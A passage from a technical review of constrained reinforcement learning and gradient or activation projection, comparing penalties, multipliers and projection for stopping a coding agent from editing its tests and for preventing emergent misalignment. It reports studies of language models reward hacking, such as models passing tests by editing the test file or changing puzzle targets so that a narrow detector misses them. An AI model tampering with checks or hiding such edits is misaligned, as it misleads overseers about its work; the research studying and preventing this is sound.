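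The score of 15 to 0 exaggerates how hard it is to find a suitable weight. In the successful runs, λ ended at about 1.83, which lies between two neighbouring grid values, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might find one there. Interpolating between their results suggests that the weight would have to be within about 3% of 1.83 to come within a point of the target, whereas the step size could vary by a factor of more than 40,000.

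This experiment trained a classifier on all 400 points at every step, which gave the exact constraint violation. A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate the violation from a sample of episodes, and the episodes change as the policy changes. The range of step sizes that work for the multiplier may therefore be much narrower in reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. They needed seven training runs to find a suitable penalty, two to bracket the target and five to narrow the range. They say a constrained method can do this in one run. In their timing tests, a multiplier added about 5% to the classifier's training time and less than 2% to the network's, so it saves time overall if it avoids a single retraining.

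Roy and colleagues found similar evidence in reinforcement learning. They trained a video game character to reach a goal while obeying up to three behavioural requirements. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a marker 90% of the time | 7 | Many |
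| Also avoid lava 99% of the time | 49 | 2 |
| Also avoid running out of energy 99% of the time | 343 | 0 |

The last row shows how quickly the search grows, but suitable weights may still exist, because seven values per requirement make a coarse grid. Achiam and colleagues found that only a narrow range of weights worked even with one constraint. With a weight of 1, their simulated four-legged robot pursued reward but behaved very unsafely, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

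Multipliers can also work poorly when there are many constraints. When Roy and colleagues imposed five at once, the agent met all of them but failed at its main task. They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and letting that constraint's multiplier also increase the weight on the main reward. This gave the agent an incentive to pass through policies that broke the other constraints on its way to a better policy that met them all. The approach therefore suits constraints that only the final policy must meet, not ones that must hold throughout training.

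### Objections to constraints

Ramirez and colleagues list five objections to their position and reply to each.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Some quantities, such as soft preferences, have no clear acceptable level, so a penalty describes them better. | They agree, and restrict their position to non-negotiable requirements. |
| A fixed penalty is practical. It needs one objective, a familiar optimiser and no extra variables. | A multiplier can keep much of the same training code and still target the requirement. |
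| A penalty with moderate tuning is often good enough. | A reasonable trade-off can still break the requirement, which is not good enough if the requirement is non-negotiable. |
| Constrained problems can be hard to solve. Training may oscillate, and damping it adds more settings. | The penalised problem is just as noisy and irregular, and the developer still has to find the weight. |
| A policy may meet its limit in training and break it on new data. | Penalties have the same weakness. |

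The reply about difficulty is incomplete. The two problems share the same noise, but a multiplier adds instability because it keeps changing the objective while the policy is learning, whereas a fixed penalty leaves the objective unchanged. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper. Plain multiplier updates fail on their sine and cosine example, and they had to add damping to make training converge.

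Their reply about new data is correct, but the problem may matter more for constraints than for penalties. A developer who has trained an agent against a 1% limit may assume the agent meets it everywhere, whereas a developer who has set a penalty weight has no such rate to assume. With either method, the developer has to measure the rate again on tasks the agent did not train on.

### Thresholds as behaviour rates

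A threshold is easy to interpret only if the cost has meaningful units. In many constrained problems, the cost is a discounted sum over an episode, and a limit of, say, 25 means little by itself. Roy and colleagues note that in one earlier robotics study, researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to find out what costs were typical.

Their 0-or-1 costs, called indicator costs, avoid this. If Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … is the total discount weight of the steps in an episode, the expected discounted cost is Z times the average probability of the behaviour at a step, with earlier steps counting more. Dividing the threshold by Z turns it into a rate. If γ = 0.99 and episodes are very long, Z is about 100, so a discounted limit of 1 corresponds to a rate of 1%. In practice, Roy and colleagues average the indicator over a batch of experience.

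An indicator can also require a behaviour. To make the coding agent run the tests in at least 90% of episodes, the developer assigns a cost of 1 to each episode without a test run and limits the rate of such episodes to 10%.

The developer still has to choose the unit for measuring the rate. Roy and colleagues measure it per time step, while the coding agent's limit is per episode. If an agent takes 50 actions per episode and edits the tests once in every other episode, it edits them in 1% of its actions but 50% of its episodes.

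The choice of indicator matters just as much. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where test tampering is easy to measure. A language model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle by editing a solution file, but it can also edit the file that contains the test. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they know when an attempt passed the test without solving the puzzle.

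After training, one model with 7 billion parameters cheated in 96.3% of attempts, always by changing the test file. Another, with 3 billion parameters, cheated in 60.7% of attempts but never edited the test file, instead changing the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. An indicator for changes to the test file would be zero for this second model, so the model would satisfy any limit on test editing. An indicator for passing with a wrong answer would catch both models, but for real software bugs a developer rarely has an independent way to check the answer.

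#### Behaviour rates in language-model training

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add indicator costs and multipliers (λ) to GRPO. They found that subtracting λ times the cost from the reward before standardising works poorly, because changing λ also changes the standard deviation by which GRPO divides, and with it the weight on the reward. They therefore standardise the reward and the cost separately and apply λ afterwards.

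They compared the two versions in a small grid world with 1% limits on stepping in lava and on letting the battery run low. When they standardised the reward and cost separately, the multipliers adjusted until both rates rose towards 1%. When they combined the reward and cost before standardising, both rates stayed near zero even though the multipliers were small. These lower rates were a side effect of the normalisation and not a result of the limits, though a developer might still prefer them.

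Separate standardisation also magnifies rare costs. If one of 16 attempts edits the tests, its cost is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, but if half of them do, the cost of each edit is only one standard deviation above it. The multiplier therefore no longer equals the reward deducted for each edit, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original objective exactly. The threshold keeps its meaning, however, because the multiplier still responds to the measured rate of edits.

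In a driving benchmark, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters was trained to comply with each of three rules in 99% of scenes. In real test scenes chosen for their difficulty, it stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time, up from 78.9% before reinforcement learning but short of the 99% target. The best of four runs with fixed, hand-picked weights reached only 76.5%, although it made more progress along the route. The constraint clearly did better than the fixed weights, but the four runs covered only two sets of weights.

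Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics problems. They made short answers the objective and put a constraint on correctness, so that a model could not shorten its answers by getting them wrong. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the problems. An earlier method for combining several rewards produced answers half as long but solved only 76.8%. This approach handles the length example from the previous section differently, by keeping brevity a matter of degree and placing the limit on correctness, which the developer is unwilling to lose.

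### Enforcing the limit within each update

Instead of waiting for a multiplier to react, the older algorithms in this part of the field build the limit into each policy update.

In Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), Achiam and colleagues choose the change in parameters, v, by solving a small problem:

maximise g·v subject to (J_C − d) + b·v ≤ 0 and ½ vᵀHv ≤ δ.

The first condition requires a linear estimate of the new cost to stay within the limit. The second is a trust region, which restricts how far the policy can move in one update. The matrix H approximates how quickly the KL divergence from the old policy grows, and δ is the maximum divergence allowed. Keeping v small also keeps the linear estimates reasonably accurate.

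The solution is proportional to H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is a multiplier for the cost. Unlike λ in the primal-dual method, ν is computed from scratch at every update, so earlier batches do not make it lag. CPO then shortens the step if sample estimates show that the step would still break the limit. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by including in the cost an estimate of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon. They prove a bound on how far an exact update can exceed the limit.

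If the policy is far over the limit, there may be no step within the trust region that satisfies the linear condition. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update into two parts. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes the step s that best improves the reward within the trust region. It then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linear cost limit. When H is the identity matrix, the full update is

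v = s − max(0, (b·s + J_C − d)/(b·b)) b.

The method is one-sided, despite the word "projection" in its name. If the reward step leaves the policy within its limit, the maximum is zero and the formula subtracts nothing. Two-sided projection would drop both the maximum and the term J_C − d, removing all movement along b.

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) enforces the limit without a multiplier or a projection. At each update, the algorithm checks whether the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance. If it is, the algorithm takes an ordinary reward step, and if not, it takes a step that aims only to lower the cost. The effect resembles a hinge penalty with a very large weight, since the reward has no influence while the policy is over the limit. At the end, the algorithm picks its output at random from the policies that passed the check.

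Xu and colleagues argue that this switching is faster than waiting for a multiplier to adjust. In the example above, λ continued to penalise test editing for eight more updates after the rate had fallen to 0.4%. CRPO would have gone back to maximising the reward at the next update.

The two-parameter agent shows how the three algorithms differ. Let g = (2, 1) and b = (1, 0), and let H be the identity matrix. Each reward or cost step has a maximum length of 0.01, so it can change the edit rate by at most one percentage point. CRPO's tolerance is zero. Each cell gives the change in the edit rate, in percentage points, followed by the change in the repair parameter, in hundredths.

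| Current edit rate | CPO | PCPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | +0.60, +0.80 | +0.60, +0.45 | +0.89, +0.45 |
| 1% | 0, +1.00 | 0, +0.45 | +0.89, +0.45 |
| 3.69% | −1.00, 0 | −2.69, +0.45 | −1.00, 0 |

At an edit rate of 0.4%, CPO uses all the slack in the constraint and the rest of its step improves the repairs. PCPO reaches the same edit rate but gains less reward, because its projection removes part of the reward step without replacing it. CRPO overshoots to 1.29% and comes back down at the next update.

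At 3.69%, the CPO and CRPO updates don't use the reward. CPO needs two recovery steps before it can satisfy the limit, and its third update reaches 1% while also improving repairs. PCPO returns to the limit immediately, but only by moving almost three times as far as the trust region allows. Its linear estimates are less reliable at that distance, and the worst-case bounds that Yang and colleagues prove become looser as the violation grows.

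If the gradient is instead g = (−2, 1) and the agent is at the limit, all three algorithms take the full reward step, which lowers the edit rate by 0.89 points. None of them restricts a step that improves both reward and cost.

#### A current refinement

CPO and PCPO have to work with H⁻¹, which is expensive for large networks. Belouadah and colleagues keep the cheaper multiplier method and add a correction that takes effect as soon as the policy is over its limit. To first order, the shortest step back to the limit is

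−((J_C − d)/(b·b)) b.

CSPO aims to cover a fraction α of this distance. In effect, it replaces the multiplier λ in the policy update with

λ + α · max(0, J_C − d)/(b·b).

Dividing by b·b scales the correction to the steepness of the cost, because a large change would overshoot when the cost is very sensitive to the parameters. For an agent at 3.69% with α = 0.3, the full correction would lower the edit rate by about 0.8 points, regardless of the length of b. The actual change also depends on the learning rate and the reward.

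The correction is the gradient of a quadratic penalty on the excess, so it fades as the policy approaches the limit. A quadratic penalty alone would leave a small violation, as the previous section showed. In CSPO, λ maintains the pressure at the limit, and the correction only speeds up the policy's return to it. The correction is zero below the limit, so it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem. CSPO with α = 0 is the ordinary multiplier method.

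The developer must also choose α. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for robot running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, because they expect larger and more sudden violations in running. They also suggest setting α automatically to the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit, divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1. Under a 1% limit, an agent at 1.2% would get α = 0.2, and one at 2% or above would get α = 1.

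The correction depends on a good estimate of b, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that this estimate may be noisy when costs are sparse. Test editing is a sparse cost, so near a 1% limit CSPO has to estimate both the direction and the size of its correction from the few episodes in each batch that contain an edit.

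## The case for two-sided projection

The constrained methods in the previous section all compare a measured cost with a threshold. Two-sided projection needs only a direction and blocks all movement along it, so it has no penalty weight, threshold or multiplier step size to set.

Two-sided projection also doesn't require the developer to know which way along the direction is harmful. This helps when the direction comes from inside the model, but not with test editing, where the cost gradient points towards more edits by definition. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, but the sign of each direction is arbitrary. A developer may be able to tell that a direction is related to deception without knowing whether moving along it makes the model more deceptive or better at spotting deception.

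Finally, projection removes the part of the reward gradient that points along b, so to first order no amount of reward can push the agent in that direction. By contrast, a limit lets the agent edit tests up to the threshold, and a fixed penalty lets it edit them whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Projection also adds no pressure of its own to reduce the measured amount of test editing, whereas a penalty favours hiding edits from a detector as much as stopping them.

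### The formulas

With b scaled to length 1, the projection formula from the first section becomes

v = g − (g·b) b.

The one-sided rule for an active constraint subtracts the same amount, but only when g·b is positive:

v = g − max(0, g·b) b.

To remove several directions at once, the developer makes them orthonormal (each of length 1 and at right angles to the others), puts them in the columns of a matrix B, and computes

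v = g − B(Bᵀg).

The one-sided rule is harder to extend to several directions. Removing a harmful movement along one direction can create a harmful movement along another, so the developer has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Making the directions orthonormal first doesn't help, because it mixes them, and the sign of a movement along a mixed direction no longer shows whether the movement is harmful.

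A projected step still raises the reward, to first order, unless the projection removes all of g. Since v is at right angles to the part removed, g·v equals the squared length of v, which can't be negative. Projection also removes little of the first-order gain if the removed directions have little to do with the reward. Removing 4 random directions from a space of 5,120 dimensions reduces the gain by less than 0.1% on average. But the reduction can be much larger when the unwanted behaviour helps to earn reward. In the two-parameter example, projection removed four fifths of the gain.

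### Origins in continual learning

Both rules come from research on continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used inequalities. Its method stores some examples from each old task and checks whether the next update would raise the loss on any old task's examples. If so, it replaces the update with the nearest one that would not. The inequalities still allow the old losses to fall, so learning a new task can improve performance on earlier ones. In a test with rotated handwritten digits, accuracy on earlier tasks ended about five points higher, on average, than it had been just after the network learned them.

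Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, used two-sided projection instead. They store gradients of the network's outputs on old examples, rather than gradients of its losses, and remove any part of a new update that lies along them, in either direction. Lowering a loss is an improvement, but changing an already correct output in either direction risks making it wrong. They also point out that the loss gradient is close to zero on examples the network has learned well, so it carries little information about what to protect.

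Two-sided projection and A-GEM, the one-sided method of Chaudhry and colleagues, performed about equally well. After five tasks with scrambled digit images, accuracy on the first task was 60.6% with ordinary training, 79.5% with two-sided projection and 85.5% with A-GEM. On the second task, two-sided projection was slightly more accurate than A-GEM, at 88.9% compared with 87.0%.

### What to project

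The formulas above remove chosen directions from weight updates. Other methods discard everything outside a trusted set of directions, or remove a direction from the model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. (Safety filters project individual actions rather than updates.)

#### Keeping only trusted directions

A developer who can't identify the harmful direction may still be able to identify directions that legitimate learning uses. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* builds on this idea using singular value decomposition, which splits the change in a weight matrix into components ranked by size, each with its own output direction. In a run without reward hacking, the leading output directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, the similarity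 was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

The method first trains the model for a few supervised steps on clean data. It decomposes the resulting change in each weight matrix and keeps the top K output directions, u₁ to u_K, with their singular values σ₁ to σ_K. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient matrix G with

G′ = Σ αᵢ uᵢ(uᵢᵀG), where αᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K).

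With K = 1, this is a strict projection onto one output direction. With a larger K, it also shrinks the movement along each direction. For example, two directions with singular values of 3 and 1 keep 75% and 25% of their movement.

The experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward used for training approached 0.9 within about 50 steps as the model learned to exploit the loophole. With K = 1 this did not happen within 400 steps, while K = 5 and K = 10 delayed it until about step 200. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

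| Training | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

In these results the method delays reward hacking, and the delay is long only for K = 1. If the stated batch size counts responses, an epoch is about 95 steps, so the table's last column stops near step 190. That is just before the end of the period in which K = 5 and K = 10 are known to have resisted hacking, so the table can't show whether their true reward fell afterwards. The paper describes the study as preliminary. The method also brings back some tuning, since the developer has to choose K and the length of the clean training phase.

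#### Removing a concept from activations

Most of the other evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as code with hidden security flaws, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tried to let a model learn the narrow task without the broader change.

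They compare a model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tune, extract the main directions of difference, and read the texts that score highest or lowest on each one. Some directions respond to text about crime, violence or secrets. They then fine-tune the original model again, replacing each activation vector h at the chosen layers with

h − V(Vᵀh),

where the columns of V are the unwanted directions. Later layers therefore receive no information along V. The training signal passes back through the same operation and loses its component along V too, so earlier layers get no encouragement to write there. After training, the developer removes the operation and runs the model normally.

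The method cut the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, and both could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were more misaligned at the same level of coding performance, so less training does not explain the improvement. Removing random directions also worked less well than the method.

In a follow-up, Casademunt separated the effect on activations from the effect on gradients. In one of the two models, removing the directions from activations while letting gradients flow normally worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, this did nothing, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. Casademunt could not explain why the models differed.

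The follow-up also supports the argument about signs. Casademunt replaced the projection with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations throughout training. The vector was a multiple of the average projection onto the unwanted directions. One model needed a negative multiple and the other a positive one, so a developer who used the same sign for both would have failed with one of them. The full projection worked in both, but it can also shift the average activation. If activations along a direction average 3, setting them to zero shifts them by −3 on average, and Casademunt suspects that this shift accounts for much of the benefit in one of the models.

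#### Activations, gradients and signed steering

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied the same directions to activations and to weight gradients. To find them, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small "persona" subspace before any harmful fine-tuning.

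Removing this persona subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace from the weight gradients barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. Nadaf interprets this to mean that the model reads the persona through these directions, but the weight changes that install it mostly lie elsewhere. The comparison is not exact, because the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient runs only two.

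The activation result also had a drawback, because the model's score for following the narrow bad-advice task fell from 0.902 to zero. That score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any intervention that made all answers safer would have lowered it. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the projection removed misalignment specifically or the model's ability to play a bad character at all.

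Projecting gradients can work if the direction comes from the weights. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model normally and find the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, with input direction v and output direction u. They then discard that model, start again, and remove the component along uvᵀ from each new gradient matrix. This blocks only the pairing of v with u. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the method eliminated misaligned answers and kept 98% of the ordinary fine-tune's performance on the narrow task.

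Their method assumes that the unwanted trait dominates the weight change. This may not hold in reinforcement learning. *Directional Alignment* reports that the leading component of the weight change accounts for much of the improvement in performance, so removing it could remove what the developer wants the model to learn. Nadaf also tried directions taken from weight changes, using a subspace shared by several misaligned models, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

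Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested both projection and signed steering. Projection reduced misalignment in a model that learned insecure code. But when they fine-tuned a smaller model on bad medical advice and steered its activations away from the persona, misalignment doubled. They attribute this to the optimiser compensating for the steering by learning to move further towards the persona.

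Misalignment rates depend on the test questions and the judge, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Intervention during fine-tuning | Without it | With it | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Remove from activations | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf | Remove from weight gradients | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |
| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues | Remove from weight gradients | 4.0% | 0.0% | – |
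| Drake and Eberstadt | Remove from activations | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Steer away | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

The steering result held in all three training runs, whereas Drake and Eberstadt's projection result comes from only one. They conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful, but their experiment shows this only for steering. Nadaf's projection worked on openly bad advice, though with a different model size and fine-tuning method. Together, the two results favour projection over signed steering, because steering with the seemingly obvious sign made matters worse.

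All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of examples. A model may be able to reproduce insecure code without adopting a malicious persona, so blocking the persona need not prevent it from learning the task. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and the unwanted behaviour may earn the reward. If a projection blocks one way of cheating, training will still reinforce any other way the model tries.

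### Protecting capabilities from safety training

Developers also use the same algebra to hold useful abilities in place while they train a model to be safer. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this in reinforcement learning with a method based on GRPO. They run general tasks through the original model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. If a safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

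(W + Δ)K = WK,

so the layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same. To find such updates, they compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, keep those with eigenvalues close to zero in a matrix Û, and multiply each safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ.

For a single layer with fixed inputs, this protection is exact however large the step. In practice it is approximate, because few eigenvalues are exactly zero and the method treats any below 0.0005 as zero. The method does not protect inputs unlike those in K. Niu and colleagues report better safety than competing methods on seven benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability.

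Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect losses on general tasks instead of layer outputs. Their method, OGPSA, computes gradients on small sets of these tasks, turns them into an orthonormal basis U, and replaces each safety gradient g with g − U(Uᵀg). It recomputes U periodically as the model changes. In a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, OGPSA raised the average improvement across their benchmarks from 33.98% to 42.74% for a Qwen model and from 19.74% to 32.98% for a Llama model. They state that the protection holds only to first order. A one-sided rule would also let safety training improve general ability, but a developer may be content to keep that ability unchanged.

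*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses projection to protect the reward, taking a correction that would reduce known reward hacks and removing the part that would change the rate at which the verifier accepts answers. In the two-parameter example, with g = (2, 1) and b = (1, 0), the correction becomes a multiple of (−0.2, 0.4). Adding 10 times that vector to g gives (0, 5), which stops the growth in test editing and keeps the full reward gain of 5. This update has the same direction as the ordinary projection, (0, 1), but is five times as long, so the first-order calculation is less reliable.

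### Where projection falls short

A step at right angles to b leaves the cost unchanged only if the step is very small. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made their method worse for this reason. Small errors can also accumulate. If curvature adds 0.002 percentage points to the rate of test editing at each step, 1,000 steps take it from 1% to 3%. A multiplier would respond to this increase, but projection would not, because its formula contains neither the current cost nor the threshold.

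The optimiser can introduce a further error. Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, rescale each parameter's gradient separately and add momentum from earlier steps. Suppose b points along (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), perpendicular to b. If the optimiser halves the second entry, the step becomes (1, −0.5), which has a component along b again. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in one of their models and found that the projection still reduced the alignment between the final weight change and the blocked direction by an average factor of 49.

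Two-sided projection also discards updates that would reduce the unwanted behaviour. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules directly in *CORD*, although in a setting without unwanted behaviour. They trained a shopping agent on task reward and distillation, in which the agent learns from a copy of itself that has extra instructions. They protected one objective by projecting the other's gradient, either only when the gradients conflicted (one-sided) or always (two-sided). The figures are success rates.

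| Protected objective | Weight on distillation | No projection | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.001 | 55.75% | 59.35% | 62.65% |
| Reward | 0.005 | 56.75% | 61.85% | 61.25% |
| Distillation | 0.001 | 55.75% | 58.35% | 38.90% |
| Distillation | 0.005 | 56.75% | 61.90% | 62.10% |

Each configuration had only one training run, so the differences of a few points may be noise. The fall to 38.90% is much larger and has a plausible cause. When distillation is protected, two-sided projection removes the reward gradient's entire component along the distillation gradient, even when both objectives favour the same change. Only the distillation step remains in that direction, and its weight of 0.001 makes it tiny. The agent therefore hardly moves in a direction that would have helped both objectives.

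Projection also does not undo behaviour that is already present, such as the coding agent's initial 3.69% rate of test editing. This mattered less in the fine-tuning studies, where the models started with little or no misalignment. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about a third. A developer whose agent is over the limit would first have to bring the behaviour under it with a penalty or a constraint, and could then use projection to keep it there.

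How well projection blocks alternative routes to the unwanted behaviour depends on where b comes from. If b is the exact gradient of the cost, recomputed at every step, the projection blocks every route that raises the cost, while a fixed direction from inside the model blocks only one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested a fixed direction computed from the difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers. With this direction removed from the gradients, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one epoch but 3.3% after two, which they attribute to the model finding other directions for the same persona. kh4dien and colleagues warn of the same problem with activations, and add that a model prevented from using one concept may generalise in some other unwanted way.

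Even an exact gradient can't account for unwanted behaviour that the cost doesn't measure. In Countdown-Code, for example, a cost that counts only edits to the test file misses changes to the target numbers.

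## Whether a fixed penalty can reproduce a constrained solution

Suppose a developer trains the coding agent with a Lagrange multiplier, and the multiplier settles at 2. From then on the agent trains on the reward minus 2 times the cost, which is an ordinary penalised reward. A second developer who used 2 as a fixed weight from the first step might still get a different agent, because policies with the same penalised score can have very different costs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) offers the best theoretical support for expecting the same agent, but its theorem concerns the score that the best policy achieves.

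### Why the duality gap is zero

For a weight λ, let D(λ) be the best weighted score that any policy can reach:

D(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ].

D(λ) is never lower than the best constrained reward, because the best feasible policy π* is one of the candidates and its cost is within the limit, so the second term cannot lower its score. The lowest value of D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is the tightest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is how far it exceeds J_R(π*). Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with some slack.

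This is surprising, because the expected return isn't a concave function of a policy's action probabilities. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing correctly at two steps in a row, and a wrong choice at the first step ends the episode. A policy that is always right earns 1, and one that is always wrong earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that is right half the time at each step, which earns 0.25 in expectation, less than the two policies' average return of 0.5.

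Paternain and colleagues avoid this difficulty by describing each policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the share of its discounted time that it spends in situation s taking action a. The return is then a plain weighted sum,

J_R = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a),

and the cost has the same form. Both are linear in ρ. The average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, which chooses action a in situation s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total for s. In the example, only the first policy ever reaches the second step. The matching policy is therefore right half the time at the first step and always right at the second, and it earns 0.5.

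So if one coding agent never edits the tests and passes 60% of the time, and another edits them in 2% of episodes and passes 64%, some policy edits them in 1% and passes 62%. The graph of the best reward against the cost never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. A line of some slope, λ*, therefore touches the curve at the limit d and is never below it. A policy's weighted score is the height at d of the line with slope λ through the policy's point on the graph, so at λ* the best weighted score equals the best constrained reward.

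Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the weights and varying the thresholds trace out the same trade-offs.

### Equal scores, different policies

The line can touch the curve at a corner or along a straight edge. If it touches along an edge, policies with different costs tie for the best weighted score.

In the two-state problem from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the whole curve is one straight edge. Moving right adds 1 to the main reward but takes 1 from the second, whose average must not fall below zero. This time, let the agent start on the left with probability 0.8, and let p be the probability that it stays there. Its averages, including the +1 on both rewards when it starts on the right, are

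main reward: 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p)

second reward: 0.2 − 0.8(1 − p).

The limit requires p to be at least 0.75, and a smaller p earns more, so the best policy stays 75% of the time. It earns 0.4 and meets the limit exactly. A fixed weight w on the second reward gives the score

0.2(1 + w) + 0.8(1 − p)(1 − w),

and its best value depends on p only through the sign of 1 − w.

| Weight | Best policy on the left | Main reward | Second reward | Weighted score |
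|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Always move right | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.46 |
| 1 | Any | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.6 to 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.42 |

The best score is lowest at a weight of 1, where it is 0.40. This equals the best constrained reward, so the duality gap is zero. But no weight selects the policy that stays 75% of the time. With a weight below 1, the best policy breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, it gives up half of the achievable reward. At exactly 1, the right policy scores the same as one that always breaks the limit.

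The limit also cannot be inferred from the weight. If the developer relaxed the limit from 0 to −0.2, the best policy would move right half the time, but the optimal multiplier would still be 1.

The blog post uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight is enough. With the weight fixed, the problem is an ordinary decision process, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. So if every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the constraint, a policy can be optimal for the weighted reward without solving the constrained problem. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

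A mixture of two penalised policies can reproduce the constrained solution even when neither policy does so alone. If the developer trains one agent with a weight of 0.9 and another with 1.1, and uses the first in a quarter of episodes, the average main reward is 0.4 and the average second reward is zero. However, the developer has to measure both agents against the limit to choose that proportion. A hinge penalty with a large enough weight also breaks the tie.

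#### The monitoring problem

Two years after proving the zero duality gap, the same four researchers qualified its meaning in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They describe an agent that patrols three regions. From region 0 it must move to region 1 or region 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to region 0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in region 0.

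The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability in every region, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each. To turn this into a single reward, the developer would give the agent 1 for each step in region 0, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to region 0 at every opportunity and spends half its time there. That leaves only half for regions 1 and 2, which need two thirds between them. If either weight is above 1, the agent settles permanently in the region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward and every policy is optimal.

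Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best feasible policies always maximise the weighted reward at the optimal multipliers, but other policies can maximise it too. In the monitoring problem every policy does, so knowing the multipliers doesn't narrow the choice.

This is a problem for multiplier methods as well as fixed penalties. In the monitoring problem, the multipliers keep crossing 1 and the policy keeps switching, so the multipliers never settle as the second developer expected. The time average is correct, but a developer who stops training at an arbitrary step may get a policy that never leaves region 1.

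#### How often ties matter

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, since constrained problems often need random policies. But the amount of randomness is usually small. According to the blog post, a CMDP with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states.

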